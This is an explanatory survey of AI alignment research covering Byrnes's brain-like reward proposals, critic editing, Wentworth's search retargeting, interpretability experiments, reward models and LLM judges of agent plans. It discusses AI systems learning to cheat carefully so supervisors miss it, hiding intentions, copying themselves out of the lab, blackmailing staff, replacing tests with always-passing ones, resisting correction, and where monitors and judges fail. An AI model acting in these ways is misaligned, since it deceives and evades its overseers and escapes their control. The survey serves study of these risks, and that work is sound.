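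The work was still a hypothesis in 2026. The third version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a 26-page preprint from May 2026, calls itself a sketch. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says the question of what code would produce good social motives is still unsolved. He has asked for more experiments and more maps of the brain's wiring. Marblestone thinks testing the theory would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

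Even with a complete account of the circuit, developers would still have decisions to make. They would presumably want the compassion without the spite, so they would need to know whether the circuit still works without the part that produces spite. They would also need to build detectors that let the system recognise people, even though it may rarely meet anyone face to face.

### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

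Compassion in this model depends on what a person is thinking, whereas most reward functions in AI depend only on what the system does or on the state of the world. Byrnes calls these reward functions "behaviorist", after the school of psychology that studied outward behaviour and ignored thoughts. Examples include the reward for winning a game and the reward in training from human feedback, where a reward model scores the text that a language model produced. An exception is a curiosity reward, which a system gets for encountering something it failed to predict.

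In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that rewards of this kind will eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for chances to do serious harm. A rule that penalises lying applies only when somebody notices the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

As a made-up example of how this would affect learning, suppose the system gains 5 points for a successful cheat, loses 20 for one that supervisors catch, and gets 0 for honest work. Suppose also that supervisors catch 90% of clumsy cheats and 5% of careful ones.

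- Clumsy cheating earns 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.5 on average.
- Careful cheating earns 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 on average.

The critic learns to value careful cheating above honesty and to put a low value on clumsy cheating. A penalty of 100 would lower the value of careful cheating to −0.25. But if the system found a way to cheat that supervisors caught only 1% of the time, cheating would be worthwhile again, at 3.95 points. Better supervision helps, but the system still learns to weigh the chance of being caught.

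Byrnes adds that a hidden copy of the system, loose on the internet and collecting money and computing power, would help with almost any goal. The copy could run extra experiments for a system that values good scientific papers, or blackmail the laboratory's staff for one that values reward itself. He concedes that this part of the argument "is not airtight", since reinforcement learning often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward.

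One of several solutions Byrnes considers is for developers to set traps, giving the AI fake chances to escape and penalising it when it takes them. He compares such an AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. The punishments taught the prisoner which escapes fail, but he will still leave if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. Byrnes recommends traps as a check on a system but not as the main way to align it.

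Another hope is that the system will learn "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will find out". Byrnes replies that game-playing critics already learn such exceptions. For example, MuZero's critic can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that the reward function could become smarter as the system does. Byrnes takes this to mean that AI assistants would help people spot bad behaviour. He accepts that this might stop a system from sliding gradually from small deceptions to large ones, but he doesn't think it would stop the system from wanting to deceive, because the assistants would still miss some cases.

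Another objection is that companies already train language models on human feedback without producing systems that want to overthrow governments. Byrnes answers that those models get most of their abilities from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback adds little ability to plan. He expects the risk to grow as reinforcement learning plays a larger part in training, and notes that models rewarded for results that can be checked automatically, such as passing a test, have often lied and cheated.

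Byrnes makes a good case that imperfect supervision rewards concealment. It's less clear that a system trained this way will come to want power over the whole world, because that depends on how it generalises from many small cheats. The claim is also hard to test, because he counts a system as scheming if it would do harm given a safe opportunity, even if the opportunity never arises and it always behaves well.

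Making the reward depend on thoughts is not enough either. Curiosity depends on thoughts, but Byrnes says it makes alignment harder. He also considers it a weakness of his article that it doesn't explain exactly why the argument for scheming fails for human social instincts.

### Correcting desires too much or too little

Part of the explanation may be that human brains don't always correct their desires. The usual learning rule keeps moving the critic's values towards the reward function's output, even when that output is wrong. If the function wrongly rewards a harmful trick, the critic will come to value the trick. Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting". For example, a system whose reward includes human approval might kidnap people's families to get that approval.

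Developers could stop the critic's learning before it absorbs such mistakes, but they would also stop it from learning things it had yet to get right. Byrnes thinks switching off all updates after a set time is too crude. He calls updating too little "under-sculpting". It leaves the system's values dependent on which experiences happened to come first and on concepts that may not hold up in new situations. For example, an AI that values helpfulness will sooner or later meet a plan that seems helpful in some ways and not in others. Byrnes says a person in that position would consult their innate social reactions repeatedly until they reached a view, whereas an AI without such reactions would have nothing comparable to consult.

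Some of Byrnes's readers were less worried, because language models already apply human moral ideas quite well to unfamiliar cases. Byrnes had argued that the cases people try are not really unfamiliar, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He told one reader that today's language models are basically fine, but he expects future systems to rely less on imitating people.

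People sometimes protect a value from their own reward system, for example by refusing heroin. An alcoholic may go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect rewriting their own reward function. This looks admirable in a person, but an AI that did the same could prevent its developers from correcting a bad value.

Byrnes thinks the best hope is to stop some updates and allow others. He illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being offers his spouse a small bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. Nobody would ever know, but he refuses because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself. On his account, the assessors behind this reaction learned from meeting real people and don't update when nobody is there, so getting away with harming someone far away never teaches them that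 distant suffering doesn't matter. The systems he expects to scheme have no part that is protected from updates in this way.

### LeCun's cost module and the "Era of Experience"

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a similar design in 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design has a hard-wired cost module, which works like a reward function with the sign reversed, and a trainable critic that learns to predict future costs. The planner looks for actions with low predicted cost. Marblestone says Byrnes's picture of the brain overlaps substantially with LeCun's proposal.

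Byrnes calls LeCun's treatment of what should go into the cost module "cursory and flawed". Hard-wiring the module has the advantage that ordinary learning can't change it, but someone still has to write the rule. If the rule measures something simple, such as whether nearby people are smiling, a capable planner may find ways to produce smiles that have nothing to do with welfare. If the rule refers to welfare itself, it needs a concept that the system hasn't yet learned when engineers build the module.

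Byrnes uses *The Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, as an example of a tradition in which designers choose an outcome and reward the system for achieving it. He expects such systems to suffer from both badly specified rewards and goal misgeneralisation. For example, a system rewarded for passing software tests might replace them with tests that always pass. A critic might also overrate a new kind of plan, and the reward function corrects the critic only after the system has acted, which would be too late if the plan was for the system to copy itself out of the laboratory.

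Researchers have usually dealt with such failures by watching for bad behaviour and adjusting the reward. Byrnes accepts that this has worked well enough so far, but he expects it to fail once a system can hide its intentions until people can no longer correct it. He considers both proposals "fundamentally doomed", though he credits LeCun, Silver and Sutton for having proposals at all, which he says most people in the field don't.

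### Whether anyone will build AI this way

Marblestone thinks the brain's reward functions deserve study whether or not Byrnes's theory is right. He says AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have underexplored the third main ingredient, the signal that determines what a network learns. He thinks neuroscience can contribute most there. Researchers could compare related species with different social instincts and look for differences in their brain circuits. He warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to an artificial superintelligence.

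The work also matters less if future AI doesn't resemble the brain. Marblestone reports that many researchers expect large language models to become capable enough without continual learning or a separate world model. If they're right, he says, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety.

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes predicted that language models would level off and that brain-like systems would eventually replace them. The builders of those systems would then have to write a reward function without knowing what to put in it. He conceded that language models had not levelled off yet. His forecast becomes weaker the longer they keep improving.

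He supports it by comparing how people and machines learn to drive. A person needs little instruction and about a week of practice, whereas self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters pointed out that a human learner has already spent years moving around in the world, and that engineers have been redesigning roads and cars for human drivers for over a century. These advantages have little to do with the brain's reward function.

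Reward design could still matter for language models. Another commenter noted that companies already give some models a written set of principles, which a second model interprets to produce the reward. The principles can refer to honesty or welfare in ordinary words because the second model has already learned what people mean by them. This avoids defining the concepts in code, but the reward is only as good as the second model's judgement.

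*The Reward Problem*, a reinforcement learning workshop paper, argues that researchers should stop writing reward functions by hand altogether. It extends to rewards Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with a lot of computing power tend to beat hand-crafted ones. Byrnes would still have people write the function, but he hopes for one that takes much of its input from learned assessors. Those assessors would need to recognise distress or deception correctly in situations unlike any they had learned from, and no one has yet shown how to build them.

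## Editing a concept into the critic after the system has learned

Once a system has learned the concept of human flourishing, developers can attach a value to that concept directly instead of defining it in a reward function. Byrnes proposes this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). By "mediocre" he means that the result might be much better than today's world, though far from the best possible future. He doesn't know whether the plan would work, but it is roughly what he would try if someone published an algorithm for a dangerous brain-like AGI tomorrow.

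### The procedure

The plan is for systems with a learned world model and a critic that scores their thoughts. Developers would:

1. Let the system learn until it has the concept they want. A system that has met a lot of human language will have some concept of human flourishing, since it needs one to understand people who use the phrase.
2. Pause the system.
3. Find the pattern of activity that stands for the concept, for instance by playing videos and recording which artificial neurons become active when someone says "human flourishing".
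4. Check the pattern by studying when else those neurons are active and what they connect to.
5. Edit the critic so that it gives this pattern a very high value.
6. Resume, letting all the older values fade while the system learns new ones for whatever helps people flourish.

Engineers could make the edit by reactivating the pattern and strengthening its connections to the critic until the critic's output is high. Byrnes at first considers setting every other value to zero at once, "just to be safe". He suggests doing this gradually when he discusses what the system would lose.

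### The moon-lover and the weighted sum

Byrnes explains the effect of such an edit with a story. Suppose the person you most admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and this impresses you so much that you become a moon enthusiast. You might spend more evenings looking at the moon, volunteer when NASA needs astronauts for a lunar mission, and collect moon-themed trading cards without anyone having taught you to like them. You would also want to stop a villain who planned to blow up the moon.

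To explain how one change could affect so many choices, Byrnes assumes that a thought has parts and that its value is roughly a weighted sum over them. The thought of a moon poster on a wall gets some of its value from the moon, some from posters on walls and some from white circles on black backgrounds. The proportions depend on what the person is paying attention to. In symbols:

V(thought) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

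Each a measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the thought activates one concept, and each w is the critic's value for that concept.

Byrnes admits that it's odd to value a bare concept. Actions and states of the world can be good because someone can do them or bring them about, but the moon is neither. People value such things anyway, and he thinks the ability is built into the brain's learning algorithm. He doubts that a clever person would reason their way out of it. If I tell you that you ought to put pebbles in your ears and you keep asking why, I eventually have to appeal to something that simply seems good or bad to you. The moon can be that thing if its value is high enough compared with the values of friendship, food and everything else.

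Now suppose developers give a weight of 10 to the pattern they have identified as human flourishing, and 0 to everything else.

| Thought | Activation of the chosen pattern | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Run a clinic | 0.8 | 8 |
| Recharge the battery | 0 | 0 |
| Recharge so that the clinic can run | 0.5 | 5 |
| Play a video of someone saying "human flourishing" | 0.9 | 9 |

The clinic scores well even though nobody gave the critic a value for clinics. Recharging scores nothing by itself, so the system neglects its battery unless the planner happens to connect the battery with the clinic. The video scores highest because the developers mistakenly picked out neurons that respond to the phrase, so the system would play the phrase instead of treating patients. With the right pattern, the video might produce an activation of only 0.2 and a score of 2.

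The formula can also give harmful plans a high score. A plan to destroy the clinic is also a thought about human flourishing, so if it activated the concept at 0.8, it would score 8. Byrnes addresses the moon version of this problem in a footnote. He thinks the villain's plan is two thoughts in a row, one with the moon present and one with it gone, and that the critic responds to the change, somewhat as in temporal-difference learning. Destroying the clinic would then take the value from 8 to 0 and count as −8. He is unsure about the details, but engineers would have to get them right, because a system that ignored the order of the two thoughts might be drawn to the harm it was supposed to prevent.

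### Telling the concept from its name

Byrnes accepts that his video method might find a pattern that represents "person saying the words" or even "person saying the words in a YouTube video". He proposes more interpretability work, meaning research into what the parts of a trained network represent, before the edited system is turned back on. For example, developers could compare the pattern's response to a silent film of a happy family with its response to a bored lecturer repeating the phrase. A pattern that represents flourishing should respond more to the family.

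He thinks it is especially important for the system to understand that the real world is real and that videos aren't. Teaching it this might require some training in a robot body, which could put careful developers at a disadvantage against competitors who skip it.

In *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!*, Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a plan but warns against relying on it alone. Some of what a system knows may be very hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson charming. Even if people could understand any one entry in the world model with enough effort, there would be millions of entries. The system would also keep learning, so developers might have to pause it repeatedly to inspect what it had learned, while a less careful company let its own system run at full speed.

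The number of entries is less of a problem for the edit itself, because developers need to find only one or a few concepts, but it becomes a problem if they want to confirm that no other entry still has a high value. Repeated pauses would matter a great deal if the concept changed after the edit, which may happen as the system keeps learning.

The system may also have no sharp concept to find. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system could have only very fuzzy concepts of what people care about. Byrnes expects the concept of human flourishing to be a loose bundle of associations. He agrees, for instance, that his system might stop people from turning themselves into something better than human, because "transhuman flourishing" doesn't match "human flourishing" very well. One of his readers was more hopeful and cited research suggesting that networks can learn abstract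 concepts fairly easily from text alone.

Another worry is that the system would cheat by changing its own beliefs so that it saw flourishing everywhere. Byrnes replies that the system would use its current values to judge any plan to change its beliefs. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't choose to be fooled into thinking it is a paper disc on the ceiling, because that wouldn't make the real moon any safer.

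A reader objected that people do something like this all the time. Some bodybuilders inject a substance that only looks like muscle, and people who value harmony often avoid every argument, which lets conflicts get worse. Byrnes agreed that a system could pursue the right value in ways that fail to serve it, even if developers carried out his plan correctly. His reply about self-deception also doesn't apply to a badly chosen pattern, because a system whose critic values the phrase isn't fooling itself when it plays the video.

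### Why "I am being helpful" is harder to find

Many alignment researchers would prefer a "corrigible" system, one that wants to help people and lets them correct it. Byrnes chose human flourishing for his example partly because he thinks developers could locate that concept in the system more easily. They can show the system a video of people flourishing. To locate "I am being helpful", they would have to record the system's activity while it was sincerely helpful, but they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere or pretending for some other purpose. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem. Very good interpretability tools might solve it.

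Showing the system a video of one person helping another doesn't avoid the problem. A person can consistently think that Alice shouldn't deceive Bob but that they themselves may deceive him. So a critic that values "Alice is honest with Bob" highly may give no value to the system's own honesty.

Human flourishing is an easier goal to find than corrigibility, but it leaves less room for mistakes. A system that cares about human flourishing may resist people if it believes they are about to reduce it, whereas a corrigible system would let its developers correct a bad edit. Byrnes is "slightly skeptical" that an obedient helper is the right aim anyway, and he treats the choice of goal as an open question.

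Byrnes rules out some other goals because the system would have no suitable concept to edit. Coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, is so abstract that he can't say what would count as an example of it. He associates it more with blog posts about philosophy than with any state of the world. A reader suggested increasing the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. Byrnes answered that this is a thought with several steps, while the edit needs a single concept that the system already uses.

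### Keeping useful subgoals

Setting every other value to zero would remove the system's reminder to charge its battery. Byrnes says an all-knowing planner could manage without one, because it would always see that a charged battery keeps the clinic open. A real planner would often miss such connections, so it needs stored values for steps that have proved useful.

He thinks the brain stores them by passing value back from a goal to whatever helped achieve it, as the temporal-difference rule does. Suppose recharging the system's battery leads to a running clinic, which has a value of 8. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.5 and recharging itself brings no reward. The value of recharging rises from 0 to 3.6 the first time and to 5.4 the second, and approaches 7.2 with further repetition. The system would soon recharge without having to think about patients.

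But the system now assigns value to recharging, and nothing in the code marks recharging as only a means. Byrnes says the system might or might not one day pursue such subgoals at the expense of human flourishing. He takes some comfort that a subgoal gets less value than the goal it serves (here, 7.2 versus 8). He would be satisfied if flourishing kept enough value to have some influence.

Byrnes's reassurance depends on how the values combine. He describes the value of a thought both as the sum of its parts' values and as their weighted average. If it is a sum, a plan to get more batteries, computers and land, each worth 5.4 and fully activated, scores 16.2 and beats the clinic. If it is an average, the same plan scores 5.4 and loses. Acquiring resources is useful for almost any goal, so whether values are summed or averaged could decide whether subgoals take over.

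### Pausing at the right moment

The developers have to pause the system after it understands the concept but before it can resist the edit. By then it may have acquired other goals, which it would have a reason to protect. Byrnes proposes training the system for capability in the ordinary way and hoping that it understands human flourishing long before it is willing and able to hide its thoughts or make copies of itself. He calls this timing a possible point of failure but doesn't think the problem is unsolvable.

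He suggests two precautions. Developers could keep the system in a "box", an isolated environment that limits what it can affect. They could also begin with a passive stage in which it learns only by predicting what it observes. This stage suits a concept like human flourishing, which the system can learn by watching, but it would be much less useful for "I am being helpful", because the system would have had no chance to help anyone.

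Herd is more confident about the timing. He says deep networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable rate, so it seems feasible to stop one after it has learned a good deal. If the system were still below human level, developers could also try the edit several times in a contained environment and examine the result each time.

However, a system stopped early is easier to control but is likely to have a cruder concept of flourishing, and the edit builds whatever concept the system has into the critic. Nobody has built a system of this kind, so nobody knows how much time would pass between the system understanding flourishing and resisting the edit, or whether there would be any gap at all.

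### Retargeting the search

Another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, had proposed a similar edit, called "Just Retarget the Search", in his 2022 *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His proposal was for a network that nobody designed as a planner with a critic. He assumed that training would still produce a general search process inside it, one that could look for ways to achieve any goal it received. He also assumed some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that an AI will end up with many of the same concepts that people use. Developers would find the search process and the concept they wanted, then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

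Developers using Byrnes's method have less to find, because they built the critic and know where it is. Those using Wentworth's would also have to find the search process, if the network had one. But his method could apply to networks that weren't built in separate parts.

Wentworth proposes addressing the timing problem by retargeting the search repeatedly during training, starting when the search has only partly formed. He also disagrees with Byrnes about which goals would be easiest to use. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values", whereas Byrnes expects a concept about the system's relation to its user to be especially hard to identify. Neither had data to support his guess.

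Wentworth thinks a successful edit would completely remove the problem of a network learning a different goal from the one its developers were training for. The developers would still have to choose the right goal. He wouldn't want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly inaccurate edit could be disastrous.

Commenters on Wentworth's post argued at length about whether anyone could redirect a search so easily. One pointed out that no computer can consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans and pick the best. A capable system would generate perhaps ten plans, or a million, and choose among those. Most of its intelligence would be in the part that generates the plans, so changing how it chooses might not achieve much.

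Wentworth replied that a search can use shortcuts that don't depend on the goal. In a maze, for example, a program can estimate its distance from any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. If someone retargeted it at having as many pawns as possible, its stored knowledge of which endgames are won would be useless. It would have to learn new shortcuts, which could leave it far behind programs that had specialised in the new goal from the start.

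They also discussed whether the method would work on an adult human, given perfect knowledge of the brain and the ability to edit it. The first commenter expected it to fail. Wentworth expected it to basically work, but to produce someone who pursued a single goal to a degree that normal people don't. He argued that people have a search process that can take on new goals, citing tasks a colleague had handled over a couple of years, such as housing thirteen people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The commenter came to accept that a trained network could have such a process, but still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training.

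The objection also applies to Byrnes's plan. If engineers edited AlphaZero's critic to prefer losing, the policy head would keep suggesting strong moves, and the search would have to find bad moves among those the policy head had learned to avoid. A planner trained to make money might also generate very few plans for running clinics, even after its critic was edited to prefer them.

### Experiments on internal editing

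*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on redirecting a trained network from the inside. The network has 3.5 million parameters and moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, an example of goal misgeneralisation.

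About halfway through the network, its activity is a set of 128 grids, each of 16 by 16 numbers. The team looked at the grids and found 11 with high numbers wherever the cheese was. To test these 11, the team replaced their numbers with those from a different maze. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. The grids therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but they also affect behaviour in some other way.

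The team then changed a single number out of 32,768, setting it to +5.5, and the mouse often walked to the corresponding spot in the maze. Changing one number in each of the 11 grids worked slightly better. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average probability of a correct step towards the target was 0.695 when all 11 numbers were changed and 0.647 when only one was. These probabilities are for single steps, not for reaching the target. At a constant 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour.

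The team had also removed the cheese from the mazes for these measurements, so the edit had nothing to compete with. Targets far from the usual route to the top right were harder to reach. Putting real cheese on the target worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways the team hadn't found. Developers looking for "human flourishing" could similarly miss some of the patterns that represent it, and might then give a high value to the patterns they found and none to the rest.

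The main experiment changed where the network located the cheese, but not how strongly it steered the mouse toward cheese. This was more like convincing a moon-lover that the moon is somewhere else than making someone love the moon. In another test, the team measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activity, then subtracted that change while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. This comes closer to removing a goal, but the network uses a policy to choose moves, and its critic plays no part in that choice after training.

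*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a test inspired by Wentworth's proposal. The agent, a network of about 5 million parameters, had trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researcher trained probes, simple models that read a network's activity, to predict, for example, which item the agent would gather or make next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the agent's view of the game. The researcher therefore found no sign of an explicit goal in the agent's activity, and could not use the probes to steer the agent towards a different goal.

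Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each on a single reward, such as for killing cows or making torches. The researcher then transferred the weights that had changed most to the original agent. Transferring 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the agent to match the specially trained copy at the new task. An agent given weights for two tasks would mostly do both.

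The researcher thinks that the transplants strengthened reflexes for particular tasks, and that the agent probably had no long-range planning to redirect. The method also required rewarding the copies for the desired behaviour, which editing the critic is supposed to make unnecessary. It is unclear whether the method could give the agent a goal unrelated to anything it had done in training.

Recent work on critics has mostly tried to interpret them. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) altered small details of what a game-playing agent observed and recorded how its critic's value changed. They found that the critic relies heavily on the agent's inventory, such as swords and wood, as a measure of progress through the game. They did not edit the critic, but developers could use the same method to check an edit, for example by adding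 a spoken phrase to a scene and seeing whether the value jumps.

Another option is to build the concepts in from the start, so nobody has to look for them later. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with agents that first describe each situation as a list of yes-or-no concepts and then choose an action from that list. If the agent gets a concept wrong, a user can correct it while the agent is running. The correction changes the agent's view of the situation, much as moving the imagined cheese did, and it affects a policy directly. This approach also requires people to choose the concepts in advance. For human flourishing, that would bring back much of the difficulty Byrnes hoped to avoid by letting the system learn.

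Language models may contain something closer to a critic. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small set of "value neurons" predicts the value of the model's current state and can indicate the model's confidence before it starts to answer. The researchers intervened on these neurons to test whether they were specifically related to reward. A second set, which they call "dopamine neurons", can score reasoning steps and so guide a search for a better answer. Editing this signal would presumably change the model's estimate of how well it is doing without giving it a new idea of what doing well means.

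None of these experiments assigned a new value to a learned concept in a critic that chooses among a planner's proposals, and nobody appears to have published a test of Byrnes's plan, even on a small system. Some existing planning systems have the necessary parts. A researcher could take a planner like TD-MPC2, find the pattern for some object in its world model, raise the critic's value for that pattern and see whether the planner started to seek out the object in unfamiliar settings. As with MuZero, though, the world model might leave out objects that had never affected the reward.

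## Using a separately trained model to review an agent's plans

Byrnes's plan depends on finding the right concept inside a network. Developers can avoid that search by making the critic a separate model, which they train on people's judgements or instruct in words. Companies already use such critics with language models, so researchers have been able to measure how often the critics are right and how often two of them make the same mistake.

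### Learning a score from people's comparisons

A reward model is a network that takes a request and an answer and outputs one number rating how good the answer is. Developers can use that number to train a language model, in place of a hand-coded reward function, or use the reward model as a critic to choose among finished answers.

Developers seldom have ready-made scores to train it on. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that they have people's choices between pairs of answers instead. They therefore need a loss, a measure of error that training can reduce, which turns choices into scores. The usual one is based on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as:

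P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here r is the reward model's score. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]. This is the sigmoid function, σ, of the difference between the two scores, and it turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then reduces the following loss, averaged over all the pairs that people have compared:

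loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

The loss is large when the model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one, and close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher. Training therefore mostly changes the scores of pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

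The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change it, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that an answer is acceptable. A critic can still pick the best of several plans, but to veto plans it needs a cut-off, which developers would have to find by testing.

### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to use a reward model as a critic is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose someone asks an agent to cut a company's cloud-computing bill, and it proposes three plans. The reward model gives 2.1 to shutting down unused test servers, 1.7 to moving old files to cheaper storage and 2.6 to deleting old backups, so the system deletes the backups. A lead of 0.5 over shutting down the servers translates to a predicted chance of about 62% that people would prefer deleting the backups, so the choice could easily be wrong.

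This system has a planner and a separate critic but no world model, so the reward model has to score the plan from its text, without a prediction of what would happen next.

*WebGPT* (2021) describes an early test with a version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. Its developers trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons, generated 64 answers to each question, and kept the one that scored highest. People preferred these answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. When the developers used reinforcement learning to train the answering model against the reward model, people preferred its answers only 58% of the time.

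Generating more candidate answers makes it more likely that at least one is good. If a tenth of a model's answers are good, a set of four will include a good one about 34% of the time, and a set of 64 almost always will. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this helps only if the reward model can tell good answers from bad ones. A larger set also contains more answers that the reward model might overrate, and optimizing too far for its scores can make the answers worse.

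### Judging against written criteria

Developers can also give an ordinary language model a written description of what is acceptable and ask whether a plan meets it. They don't have to collect comparisons first, and they can change the critic's standards by editing the text.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. Before the agent takes a potentially damaging action, a second model checks it against more than twenty rules on matters such as sending internal data to outsiders or switching off security logs. The second model's instructions also list which systems the user trusts and which routine steps to allow, and explain how to interpret the user's requests. For example, "clean up my branches" (separate versions of the code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

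The result depends on how the judge interprets the words, as it does when some companies use written principles to produce a reward. Two judges may both interpret the words differently from the person who wrote them.

### Herd's internal review

Herd has proposed building this kind of judge into language-model agents. People would state the agent's goals in words, including the task and ethical goals. Herd thinks the most important of these is corrigibility. Byrnes expects developers to have trouble locating that concept inside a network. Under Herd's proposal, they would only have to write it down, though the model would still have to interpret it as they intended.

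Before the agent acted on an important plan, its code would call a fresh instance of a language model to review it. Herd calls this "internal independent review" and compares it to bringing in someone new to check the work of a committee. The new instance would not have taken part in the planning, so the earlier discussion could not have influenced it. With the cloud bill, the review might go like this:

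1. The planner proposes deleting the old backups.
2. The agent's code asks a new instance how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. The instance answers that the company could permanently lose records it still needs.
3. The code asks three more instances, in different words, how likely this is. They answer 2%, 6% and 10%.
4. The code averages the answers to 6% and compares the result with a limit that depends on how serious the harm would be. For permanent loss of data, the developers have set the limit at 1%.
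5. The plan is over the limit, so the agent drops it, revises it or asks a person.

A plan with a 6% chance of delaying a report by a minute would pass. Lower limits would stop more bad plans but also interrupt people more often. Herd worries that developers will be tempted to weaken a review process that rejects too much.

He nevertheless expects the alignment tax, meaning the extra money and effort the method requires and any capability lost by using it, to be low. An agent needs to check whether its plans will work anyway, and the same procedure can check whether they will do harm. He cites an experiment in which GPT-4's success on a number puzzle rose from 4% to 74% when a program had it generate partial solutions, rate them and continue from the better ones. The full procedure could still be expensive, since he guesses that an agent near human ability would need hundreds to millions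 of prompts to develop one useful plan. He suggests using smaller models for the less critical steps.

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, also uses criticism from a language model. The model drafts an answer, criticises it according to written principles and rewrites it, and the developers then train the model on the rewritten version. This training changes how the model behaves, so the criticism need not be repeated when someone uses the model. Herd's reviewer can stop a particular plan but does not change how the planner makes plans. The two methods could work together, because a better-trained planner would propose fewer plans that need stopping.

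One reader asked Herd whether the reviewer's verdicts would also serve as a training signal. Herd said they would affect only the agent's decisions, and that he hoped developers would avoid reinforcement learning in the part of the agent that controls its planning. The reader thought developers would use it anyway because it would make agents more capable. If they also used the reviewer's verdicts as part of the reward, the agent might learn to avoid getting caught, as Byrnes fears.

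Herd doesn't think internal review is reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He would combine it with training for good behaviour and with outside review by people and other AI systems.

### How accurate the judges are

Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models and language-model judges on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the judge had to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best judge, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety questions but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Large general-purpose models did somewhat worse as judges, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 79.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 averaging 76.5%.

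More recent models do well on pairs from the same benchmark, although choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave 400 such pairs to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which chose correctly 91–93% of the time. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of comparisons about safety, they averaged only 71%.

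These tests use single answers, but a reviewer of an agent has to follow many steps, including what the agent's tools returned and any change in what the user wants. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a test for this from 1,171 pairs of trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. Both trajectories in a pair attempt the same task with the same tools, and the judge must pick the better one. The researchers made this difficult by including errors that are easy to overlook, such as a plan that goes over budget or a claim that doesn't match a tool's output. They showed each pair to the language-model judges in both orders, in case a judge favoured whichever came first.

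Guessing would score 50%, and the best judge, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96%. A reward model with 70 billion parameters came close at 69.21%. GPT-5 was best at recognising a proper refusal of a harmful request, scoring 84.8%, but it scored 45.8% on the hardest plans with several turns of conversation, slightly worse than guessing. No judge reached 70% on those plans. Several fell below 50% when the material was longer than about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 25,000 words. Judges often mistakenly rewarded an agent for completing the user's original request after the user had changed it.

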